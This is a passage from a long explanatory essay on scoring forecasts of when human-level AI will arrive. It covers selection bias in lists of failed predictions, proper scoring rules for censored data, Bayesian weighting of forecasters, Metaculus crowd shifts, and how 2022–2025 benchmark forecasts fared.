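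The label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. The other group therefore included AI researchers who had given reasons for their dates. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. The paper had compared predictions that appealed to expert authority with predictions that didn't, and found them similar. Grace thought this unsurprising, since Kurzweil would give much the same date whether or not he mentioned computer hardware.

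Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again by occupation, and this time the groups differed. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. For everyone else the figure was 13%, and half of their predictions were more than 75 years ahead. AI Impacts found a similar gap in its cleaned data for predictions made since 2000, with a median of 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers.

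This dataset therefore no longer supports the claim that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable. The corrected figures show only that the groups disagree, not that experts are more accurate, and nobody can say which group was closest until AI arrives. People who already think AGI is near are probably more likely to choose a career in it, which could explain the AGI researchers' early dates even if they learned nothing about timing from the work.

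### Why every expired date is wrong

The error did not affect the paper's final argument, which used the 15 forecasts that had already failed. Their time horizons looked much like those of the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same biases. Conversable Economist drew a similar lesson from Simon and Newell, suggesting that the most expert people may be so excited by progress that they understate the difficulties.

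Failed forecasts don't by themselves show that forecasters are too optimistic. Suppose 100 people each predict a different year for the arrival of human-level AI, from 1970 to 2069, and it arrives in 2030. At the end of 2025, 56 of the forecasts have expired and all 56 are wrong, so it is true that every forecast tested so far was too early. After 2030, the full set of 100 can be scored: 60 were too early, one was right and 39 were too late.

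The record at the end of 2025 would look the same for any later arrival date, but the final verdict would not:

| AI arrives in | Wrong at end of 2025 | Too early in the end | Right | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 56 of 56 | 56 | 1 | 43 |
| 2030 | 56 of 56 | 60 | 1 | 39 |
| 2060 | 56 of 56 | 90 | 1 | 9 |

A 100% failure rate doesn't show how overoptimistic the group was. The rate is the same whether AI arrives in 2026, which would make the group only slightly too optimistic, or in 2060, which would make it far too optimistic.

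The number of unexpired forecasts is more informative. In the example, 56 failures out of 100 mean that at least 56% of the forecasts will prove too early. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, the 15 failures were 16% of the total, far too few to show a general bias. A collection with no overall bias would have about half its dates before the predicted event and half after. The median of the collection's 95 dates is 2030, so about half will have failed by then if human-level AI has not arrived.

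AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why the resemblance between the failed forecasts and the whole collection doesn't help the argument either. Short forecasts expire first, so if opinion has stayed the same, the failed forecasts should be shorter on average than the whole collection. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed, of which three were ten-year forecasts, two were twenty-year and one was thirty-year. If the failed forecasts instead resemble the whole collection, opinion has probably changed, and past failures are a weaker guide to the newer forecasts.

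AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar horizons. This is a more direct reason for concern, because people who give the same kind of answer in every decade may not be responding to what they have learned. But most of the predictions came from a period of about twenty years, so we can't learn much about long-run trends from them.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) examines a related problem in weather and economic forecasting, which arises when people check forecasts only after a dramatic event. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, for instance, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it, without asking how often they had predicted crises that never came.

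The researchers simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and made the best possible use of it. Another forecaster always predicted the long-run average. An "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome to every forecast. Over all the cases, the average error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster, 0.80 for the long-run average and 2.51 for the extremist. When the researchers graded only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did best, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35 for the perfect forecaster. The extremist also did best on these cases under the logarithmic score.

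This kind of selection distorts even proper scoring rules. If the judge grades only certain outcomes, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they would believe if they knew that one of those outcomes had occurred. For example, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of probability q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and by q² if it doesn't. Forecasters therefore score best by always reporting 100% if the judge grades only events that happened, or 0% if the judge grades only events that didn't.

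Lists of failed AI predictions cover only years in which human-level AI did not arrive, so a person who always gave it a 0% chance would have a perfect record. Once it arrives, the press may well make the opposite mistake and celebrate whoever named the right year, including people who had named a new year every year. Lerch and colleagues found that judging forecasters on selected cases distorts their ranking most when the outcome is hard to predict. With a strong enough signal, the best forecaster still ranks first, but few people would claim to have a strong signal about the year human-level AI will arrive.

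*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome can mislead even when the judge discards none of them. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting by the forecast instead, for example by grading together everyone who gave an event a 70% chance. Grouping forecasts by when people made them also avoids the problem, if the judge waits until all the dates in the group have passed or the event has happened.

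All six predictions in the AI Impacts data from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away. All six have therefore expired, and scoring them leaves out no later dates from the same period. This makes them much better evidence of optimism than the 15 failures. AI Impacts calculates that six predictions drawn at random from the full collection would all fall below its thirty-year median only 1.6% of the time. But that figure, (1/2)⁶, is correct only if the six predictions are independent, and the early researchers talked to one another. Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view.

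### How forecasts become famous

Even a complete set of published forecasts from the 1960s would leave out people who never published one. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI papers contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might come, and suggests that researchers who thought it was far off had less reason to write about it. Some did say so when asked. At a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines cleverer than people was "a long way in the future". These remarks include no dates, so they don't appear on lists of hits or misses.

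In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, when computers would reach adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The largest group was right, since the 50 years ended in 2022 without such a system. Michie apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so some people in the middle group may have had a much earlier date in mind than others. Even so, the survey suggests that most researchers at the time expected a much longer wait than Minsky's supposed three to eight years.

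AI Impacts compared later public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave clearly later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. Overall, the survey dates were about a decade later. The comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people with exciting views are more likely to announce them.

Compiling a list of failures introduces further selection. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes one prediction each from 29 notable people, all with deadlines that had passed by 28 August 2026. It acknowledges that Minsky disputed his quotation and that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given a most probable year, not a promise. All 29 predictions are false because the list includes only missed deadlines, so it is useful for finding examples but can't provide a failure rate.

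Armstrong and Sotala's collection was broader, though far from a random sample. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned version to three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who gathered the predictions worked for an institute whose co-founder belonged to the futurist circle. Muehlhauser suspects that people from a different social network, such as machine learning researchers, would have found a different set.

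### Many forecasts, one event

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive all concern the same event, however many there are. Suppose 100 forecasters each gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2000. If that estimate was sound, there was a 50% chance that it wouldn't arrive by then. If they were so optimistic that the true chance was close to zero, its non-arrival was almost certain. The non-arrival was therefore about twice as likely if they were that optimistic as if they were right, which is a Bayes factor of about 2. The factor would be the same for one forecaster as for 100. Treating the 100 misses as separate tests would wrongly give a factor of 2^100.

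A forecaster's confidence matters more than the number of forecasts. If a forecaster gave a 95% chance and that estimate was sound, a miss had only a 5% chance of happening, so the factor rises to 20. Minsky's 1967 statement therefore counts much more heavily against him than Good's 1965 statement does against Good. The early record is strong evidence that a few prominent people were overconfident about how soon AI would come. It is much weaker evidence about researchers in general, and weaker still about researchers today, who have different evidence and know about the earlier failures.

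Simon and Newell predicted that the chess milestone would take ten years, and it took forty. Because the milestone has now been reached, a forecast of it could also have been too late, as a forecast of sixty years would have been. An expired date for AGI can only have been too early. The chess prediction is only one case, chosen partly because it is famous, but it shows that leading experts could be wrong by a factor of four about a well-defined task in their own field.

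Disagreement among forecasters also proves something about their accuracy without anyone having to wait for AI. Let *m* be the average of a set of predicted dates, *s* their standard deviation and *T* the year AI arrives. The average squared error is then

s² + (m − T)².

The second part can't be negative, so the square root of the average squared error is at least *s*, whatever *T* turns out to be. Armstrong and colleagues put the standard deviation of the dates up to 2100 at 26 years, so the typical error of those forecasts by this measure will be at least 26 years, whenever AI arrives. Many individual forecasts could still be much closer, because squaring gives extra weight to the worst ones. But a person who picked one of these forecasts at random would have had little reason to trust its date.

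Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason, independent of their data, to expect poor forecasts. Studies find that experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks without it. Someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive gets no feedback until it does. The paper also distinguished steady work, whose duration managers can often estimate, from progress that needs new ideas. Its example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was then unproved, and mathematicians rarely tried to predict when it would be proved. Forecasters who extrapolated computing power, as Moravec did, had assumed that hardware was the main obstacle.

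It is hard to say whether a careful listener in the 1960s could have known whom to believe. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, would have seemed the most reliable guide available. Its authors were leading experts with a detailed plan, and they expected significant progress in a single summer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, attacked such optimism in 1965, and much of his criticism was right. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists after fifteen hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after forty. He admits that he now reads Dreyfus with hindsight.

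Another critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, argued in 1961 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found this reasoning unpersuasive, since the same theorem would seem to rule out intelligent brains. Yet the predictions for 1978, 1985 and 2000 all failed, as Taube's conclusion implied they would.

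## How can a forecast be scored while the event is still pending?

Medical researchers have the same problem as people who grade AI forecasts. When a five-year study ends, some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only that those patients will live longer than the study lasted. Statisticians call such data *right-censored* and have a method for scoring forecasts against it. The method treats the fact that an event hasn't happened yet as evidence, but doesn't count it as a failure. It also lets a grader score all forecasters at once, including those whose dates are still far off, which avoids the bias of scoring only forecasts whose dates have passed.

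### Scoring "not yet"

The method needs a forecast that gives a probability for every year. Suppose three people, A, B and C, made such forecasts for transformative AI. A gave a 50% chance to arrival by the end of 2026 and a 20% chance to arrival in 2027. B gave 20% and 10%, and C gave 2% and 1%. Each put the rest on later years or on "never".

If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, each forecaster scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to later dates, counting "never" as a later date. A scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, B scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 and C scores ln 0.98 = −0.02. Higher is better, so C is ahead. When the AI arrives, each forecaster scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to the date of arrival. If it arrives in 2027, A scores ln 0.2 = −1.61, B scores ln 0.1 = −2.30 and C scores ln 0.01 = −4.61.

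The score at arrival replaces the earlier one. Adding the two would penalize A twice for the 50% it put on arrival by the end of 2026. A had 50% left after 2026 and had put 20 points of it on 2027, so A's chance for 2027, given no arrival before then, was 40%. Adding ln 0.5 for the years through 2026 to ln 0.4 for 2027 gives ln 0.2, the score at arrival. A grader can therefore update the score every New Year by adding the logarithm of the chance that the forecaster gave to the past year's result, given the results of earlier years.

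*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula. If the event happened at time *t*, the score is ln *f*(*t*), where *f* is the forecaster's probability density (the probability per unit of time). If the event had not happened by the cut-off *c*, the score is ln *S*(*c*), where *S*(*c*) is the forecaster's probability that the event comes after *c*.

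### Why honesty pays

Rindt and colleagues prove that this score is proper. Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability *F* of happening by the cut-off and *S* = 1 − *F* of happening later, but reports *G* and 1 − *G*. The expected loss from misreporting has two parts. One is

F ln(F/G) + S ln(S/(1 − G)),

which is the loss that the ordinary logarithmic score would impose on a yes-or-no question about the cut-off. It is zero if G = F and positive otherwise. The other part is *F* times a similar measure of how far the reported spread of dates before the cut-off differs from the believed one, and it can't be negative either. If B believed 20% and reported 10%, the first part alone would cost B 0.044 on average.

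Neither part of the score depends on how the forecaster spreads the probability after the cut-off. If one forecaster expects the AI in 2030 and another expects it in 2100, but both gave the same probabilities for the years through 2026, they have the same score at the end of 2026. The grader has learned nothing from the wait about which of them is right. Forecasters still can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe.

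The proof also assumes that the cut-off is independent of the arrival date. A calendar date chosen in advance meets this condition. The condition fails if a forecasting site cancels its question as soon as a strong candidate appears, because users can't agree whether it qualifies. A grader who then recorded "not yet" would credit C just when events were favoring A.

### Scores that reward the wrong forecast

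Several popular measures for censored data are not proper. One, *survival-CRPS*, adapts the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible deadline. While the event is pending, survival-CRPS counts only the deadlines that have passed. Once the event has happened, it counts all of them, since an event that happened by 2027 also happened by 2040.

This scoring method gives forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose a forecaster assigns 20% to arrival by the end of 2026 and the other 80% to the end of 2036, knowing that the forecast will be graded at the end of 2026. If nothing has arrived by then, the placement of the later 80% doesn't affect the score. If the AI has arrived, the penalty is 0.8² = 0.64 for each of the ten years in which the forecast probability of arrival was still only 20%, or 6.4 years in total. Moving the 80% to the first week of January 2027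 would remove nearly all of that penalty and wouldn't change the score if nothing had arrived. In a simulation by Rindt and colleagues, the true distribution got a survival-CRPS of 3.88 and a deliberately false one got 1.65, where lower is better. The logarithmic score ranked the true distribution as better.

The same mistake is easy to make without a formula. Suppose a website has separate questions on AGI by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040, and a journalist grades all the questions that have resolved by the end of 2027. If AGI has arrived, all three have resolved as "yes", but if it hasn't, only the 2027 question has resolved. The journalist will grade the 2030 and 2040 questions only if the answer is "yes", so forecasters get the best score on both by answering 100%.

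Another popular measure, *concordance*, measures how often a model assigns higher risk to the patients who die sooner. It doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Higher scores are better, yet Rindt and colleagues constructed a false distribution that scored 0.75 when the true one scored 0.54. Concordance also couldn't be used for the arrival of transformative AI, because it requires several events to put in order and there is only one.

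The plain Brier score is proper for AI forecasts if a grader fixes a set of deadlines in advance and scores each one when its date comes. In medical studies, patients drop out at different times, so the usual version of the score gives extra weight to those who remain. That version is proper only if the researchers have the right weights, which they may not if sicker patients are more likely to leave. AI forecasts have no dropouts, so they need no such weights. If transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2026, A would get 0.25, B 0.04 and C 0.0004, where lower is better. If it then arrived in 2027, the scores for the deadline at the end of that year would be 0.09, 0.49 and 0.94, because A had given a 70% chance of arrival by then, B 30% and C 3%.

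Brier scores at fixed deadlines are easy to explain, but they depend on which deadlines the grader picks, and the grader can't compute them for deadlines that are still in the future.

Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, extended the Brier score to future deadlines. The grader averages the score the forecast would get if the event happens by the deadline and the score it would get if it doesn't, weighting each by the true probability of that outcome given that the event hasn't happened yet. With these weights, the score is proper for the same reason as the ordinary Brier score. But the true probabilities are what the forecasters are trying to estimate, and a grader who used his or her own estimates instead would reward forecasters for agreeing with the grader.

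Yanagisawa concludes that only one of the paper's extensions, a simple form of the logarithmic score, can be used for grading. It divides time into intervals and credits a pending forecast with the probability placed after the end of the current interval. This is accurate only if the intervals are short, and the paper's experiments suggested using more than 16 of them. *Survival Models* (2024) adds that the simple form is proper if the true curve consists of straight segments that meet at the ends of the intervals. With one-year intervals, a grader who scored A on 30 June 2027 would credit A with only the 30% placed on 2028 and later. If A had spread the probability for 2027 evenly over the year, the right figure would be 40%. The easiest way to avoid this error is to grade at the end of the year.

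### From scores to weights

A listener who has heard all three forecasters can use the same numbers to decide how much to trust each of them. By Bayes' theorem, the new weight on a forecaster is the old weight times the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the sum of these products so that the weights add up to 1:

new weight of A = (old weight of A × probability A gave) ÷ (the same product, added up over A, B and C).

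The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what was observed, so the difference between two people's scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between their forecasts. The Brier score has no such direct link to the weights their forecasts should get.

Suppose the listener starts with equal weights. If nothing has arrived by the end of 2026, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98, which add up to 2.28. A's weight becomes 0.5/2.28, or about 22%. If AI then arrives in 2027, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, which add up to 0.31, and A's weight becomes 65%.

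| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nothing by the end of 2026 | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Then arrival in 2027 | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| Or nothing by the end of 2027 either | 15% | 36% | 49% |

Two years without arrival would gradually reduce the weight on A, the early forecaster, by about half, while arrival in 2027 would immediately cut the weight on C, the doubter, from 43% to 3%.

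A pending forecast can be scored using its *hazard*, the chance per year that the event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) describes a family of proper scores for censored data that use only the hazard, including the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, each year of waiting lowers a forecaster's score by the hazard for that year, and the event's arrival adds the logarithm of the hazard at that moment. A forecaster whose hazard is always 10% a year therefore loses 0.09 more for each year of waiting than one whose hazard is always 1%. When the event arrives, the first forecaster gains ln 10 = 2.30 on the second. It would take more than 25 years of waiting to cancel that gain.

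The asymmetry doesn't depend on using the logarithm. Another score in the family adds up the squares of the reported hazards during the wait and subtracts twice the reported hazard at arrival, with lower scores better. If the true hazard is *h* and the reported one is *r*, the expected penalty per year is *r*² − 2*hr*, which is smallest at *r* = *h*. Under this score, the person who said 10% would fall behind the person who said 1% by about 0.01 a year and gain 0.18 on them at arrival, so the two would break even if the event arrived after about 18 years.

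A forecaster who predicts early arrival loses weight slowly only if the forecast leaves enough probability for later arrival or none at all. If A had given a 99% probability to arrival by the end of 2026, A's weight at that date, with no arrival, would have been about 0.6%.

Starting weights matter too. A listener who began with 10% on A, 30% on B and 60% on C would have 6%, 27% and 67% at the end of 2026. If transformative AI then arrived in 2027, the weights would be 36%, 54% and 11%, so B would lead instead of A. The weights only compare these three forecasters with each other, so they would still total 100% if all three forecasts were bad.

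### Scoring people who change their minds

Most forecasters revise their dates, so a grader has to decide which version to score. Scoring only the last one would reward a person who predicts every January that AI will arrive that year and is eventually right. The running total avoids this because it includes the earlier forecasts. After five years without AI, somebody who gave each new year a 50% chance has assigned a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, to what happened, compared with 59% for somebody who said 10% every year. The Bayes factor is about 19 in favor of the second forecaster.

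But the running total uses only the part of each forecast about the year ahead, so it can miss repeated errors about later years. Suppose a person says every January that AI certainly won't come this year but has a 50% chance of coming next year. This forecaster loses no points while the event is pending, even though AI repeatedly doesn't come in the year given a 50% chance. To catch this, a grader has to keep the old forecasts and score each one in full. If AI still hasn't come two years after a forecast was made, that forecast scores ln 0.5 = −0.69.

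Metaculus weights each version of a forecast by how long it stood. In its example, a yes-or-no question is open for five days and resolves "yes". A user makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. Metaculus converts logarithmic scores to a scale on which 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100, so the five days earn 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the average is +27. The site also calculates a *Peer score*, the average difference between one user's logarithmic score and everyone else's. This is useful for long questions because a person who joins in 2026 gets no credit for knowing that nothing happened in 2025, which the other users also know.

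When a question can resolve early, forecasters can also improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a question asks whether AGI will arrive within two years, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that it arrives at the end of the first year, a 20% chance that it arrives at the end of the second, and a 60% chance that it doesn't arrive in time. During the first year, the forecaster's actual belief is 40%. If the site averages only over the time until the question resolves, the first year's answer makes up the whole score when AGI arrives after one year, and half the score otherwise. "Yes" then gets a total weight of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.3, and "no" gets 0.6 × ½ = 0.3. Because the weights are equal, the forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 50%.

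Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the full period planned at the start, with scores of zero after an early resolution. The first year's answer then always counts for half, and 40% is again the best answer. The intelligence tournament that Merkle and Hartman describe averaged only over the days when a question was open. Its competitors therefore had some incentive to exaggerate their early forecasts when an event could end a question before its deadline, though the effect would be small for unlikely events.

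Metaculus scores a forecast of a date by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the date when the event happened. Metaculus adds a small uniform amount to every forecast's density, which limits how much a user can lose for thinking that date unlikely. If the event doesn't happen within the question's range, the score is based on the probability that the user placed beyond it. This is the same rule as for a pending forecast, but Metaculus applies it only at the end of the range.

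The question about the first "weakly general" AI system has a date range that ends in January 2200, long after today's users will have died. In mid-2025 the combined forecast gave a 1.7% chance that the event would come after that date, according to Metaculus. The long range also limits the score anyone can get. The question opened in January 2020, so if it resolves in early 2027, seven years of scores will be averaged over 180 years, with the remaining years counted as zero. A user who scored +100 on every day of those seven years would finish with about +4. The users' ranking on this question stays the same, but the question counts for very little beside one that lasts a month.

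### The crowd's moving date

Until the question resolves, outsiders can still score the Metaculus crowd themselves, at least roughly, from the quartiles that the site publishes. The forecast has moved a great deal. In mid-2023 the crowd expected such a system by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Later versions of the Metaculus page gave these dates:

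| Date of the Metaculus page | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 20 November 2025 | 7 February 2027 | 4 December 2029 |
| 18 July 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 |
| 5 September 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 19 May 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | – | 17 October 2027 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 |
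| 26 July 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |

The crowd forecast of 30 June 2025 gave a 25% chance of arrival by 20 November 2025. When that day passed without the system arriving, the forecast's score was ln 0.75 = −0.29. The question was still open on 26 July 2026, a little over halfway between the first quartile and the median. A straight line between the two gives about a 39% chance of arrival by then, so the score was about ln 0.61 = −0.49. The crowd was behind a forecaster who had been certain that the system would not arrive by a Bayes factor of about 1.6. If the question is still open when the median passes in February 2027, that factor will be only 2. The system's absence so far is therefore weak evidence against the mid-2025 crowd.

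Between June 2025 and June 2026, the crowd's median moved sixteen months later, from February 2027 to June 2028. A median moves later as time passes without the event, even if nobody learns anything else, so the shift need not mean that the crowd became more sceptical. Suppose the crowd had kept its June 2025 forecast, removed the dates that had passed, and scaled up the rest. The dates up to 20 June 2026 held about 37% of the original probability, so the new median would fall where the old curve reached 68%. That is around March 2029 if we draw a straight line between the published quartiles, or some months earlier if the curve flattened quickly after early 2027. Waiting alone therefore seems enough to explain the whole shift, and the crowd may even have become slightly more optimistic about the years ahead.

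Over the following five weeks, however, the median moved almost ten months earlier, from June 2028 to September 2027, which the passage of time alone can't explain. Users may have responded to news, or the mix of users may have changed. The cause probably wasn't something peculiar to the question's four tests, because the crowd's median for a separate, much harder question, on the first "general" AI system, also moved earlier over the same weeks, from February 2033 to November 2030.

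Other forecasters also moved back and forth. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* collected forecasts from people who had published at least two under roughly similar definitions of AGI. Several, including Kokotajlo and Amodei, moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. FutureSearch comments that a good Bayesian shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update.

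That is true of the average update but not of the most likely one. In the example of the three forecasters, C gave a 3% chance to arrival by the end of 2027. C also saw a 2% chance that this figure would rise to 100% by the end of 2026, and a 98% chance that it would fall to about 1%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 3%, but C could predict with 98% confidence that the next update would be a small one downwards. So if a forecaster's dates slip a little every year, a grader can't tell from that alone whether the forecaster is reasoning badly.

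Comparing forecasts made at different times requires a similar correction. Suppose the "weakly general" system arrives on 1 June 2027. Judging by the quartiles, the crowd of July 2026 put about three times as much probability on dates around then as the crowd of June 2025 did. But the later crowd already knew that the system hadn't arrived by July 2026. If we remove the dates before July 2026 from the earlier forecast and scale up the rest, the ratio falls to about 1.8. Only the remaining difference could reflect better judgment or better information about what was still to come.

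## How have forecasts of nearer AI milestones scored since 2022?

Many forecasts about smaller steps in AI have come due since 2022, including scores on standard tests, a medal at a mathematics contest and the revenue of AI companies. Forecasts of these milestones can be too early or too late, whereas an AGI date that has already passed can only have been too early, so the results show whether forecasters tend to expect progress too soon or not soon enough. Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI systems would gain new abilities, but the slower forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy have held up so far.

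### The 2022 tournament

The XPT, the tournament that asked about Nick Bostrom, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its 169 experts and superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side moved the other much.

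Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had put on four results that AI systems went on to reach:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
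|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Their logarithmic scores are ln 0.023 = −3.77 and ln 0.086 = −2.45. A forecast of 50% would have beaten both groups, scoring 0.25 and −0.69. The groups look almost equally bad on the Brier score, but their logarithmic scores differ by 1.32, the logarithm of the 3.7 ratio in the table.

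One unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of many unrelated events should see about one in 43 of them happen. But the superforecasters put no more than about 20% on any of the four results, and 9.7% on average. The experts also thought the results unlikely, but less so, giving them 24.6% on average.

### One surprise or four?

If the four results are independent, a grader could use Bayes' theorem to compare the groups by multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65. A listener who began with equal trust in the two groups would then put more than 98% probability on the experts.

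The results were not independent. Large language models did well on all four tests, for much the same reasons. Suppose the participants had considered only two possibilities: fast progress in language models, which would produce all four results, and slow progress, which would produce none. The first result would then imply the other three, so those three would add no evidence. The right factor would be a single ratio from the table rather than the product. The ratios average about 3, which would move the listener only from 50% to about 75%.

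The factor is probably between 3 and 65. A system that reads long passages well can still fail at Olympiad geometry, so each result added some evidence. But nobody can calculate the exact factor from four separate probabilities, because they don't determine how likely a group thought it was that all four results would happen.

The percentages are also group figures, and multiplying them makes a divided group look worse than it was. Suppose one member of a two-person group gives each of four independent results a 40% chance, and the other gives each 2%. The group's average for each result is 21%, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.21⁴, or about 0.2%. But the first member's probability for all four together is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, and the second's is almost zero, so the average is 1.3%, more than six times as high. The published figures show that the experts as a group were less surprised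 than the superforecasters, but not that any particular expert was a better forecaster than any particular superforecaster.

The experts may also have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect their technology to advance quickly. That tendency made their forecasts less accurate on climate technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

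Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9%. The result would favor the experts by a factor of 9 if he does, and the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.1 (0.99/0.91) if he doesn't.

### Two forecasts of the same gold medal

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had publicly forecast the Olympiad result before the XPT began. They disagreed about whether AI would improve fairly smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps, and wanted a question about the next few years on which their forecasts would differ. In late 2021, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

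If we take Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, the Brier scores are 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, and the Bayes factor is 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. That is weak evidence in a dispute about how AI develops. The factor would be larger if Yudkowsky had a higher probability in mind, but "16% or more", like Karnofsky's "at least 10%", gives only a lower bound.

AI Forecast Ledger lists the medal as a hit for Yudkowsky, although he gave it a 16% chance and so thought it probably wouldn't happen. He deserves credit for giving it twice the probability that Christiano did, but a list of hits and misses can't show that.

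Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the Olympiads through 2025. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved all but the hardest of the six problems, earning 35 of the 42 points. Christiano's Brier score is therefore 0.85 on the medal and 0.0016 on the hardest problem, though the two forecasts were about much the same ability.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

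Forecasters who looked only a year ahead did much better. Around the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most respondents had heard of the survey through the website's newsletter or its posts on X. They expected rapid progress, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts for five tests were mostly close:

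| Test | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

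SWE-bench Verified is the exception to the pattern of respondents underestimating progress. They expected the score to rise by about 16 percentage points, but it rose by 9. Some had reasoned that AI companies train their models specifically to do well on this test, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass 50%. Epoch AI thinks those arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped where it did. Flawed questions don't seem to explain the shortfall, because for 87% of the problems, at least one model had found a solution.

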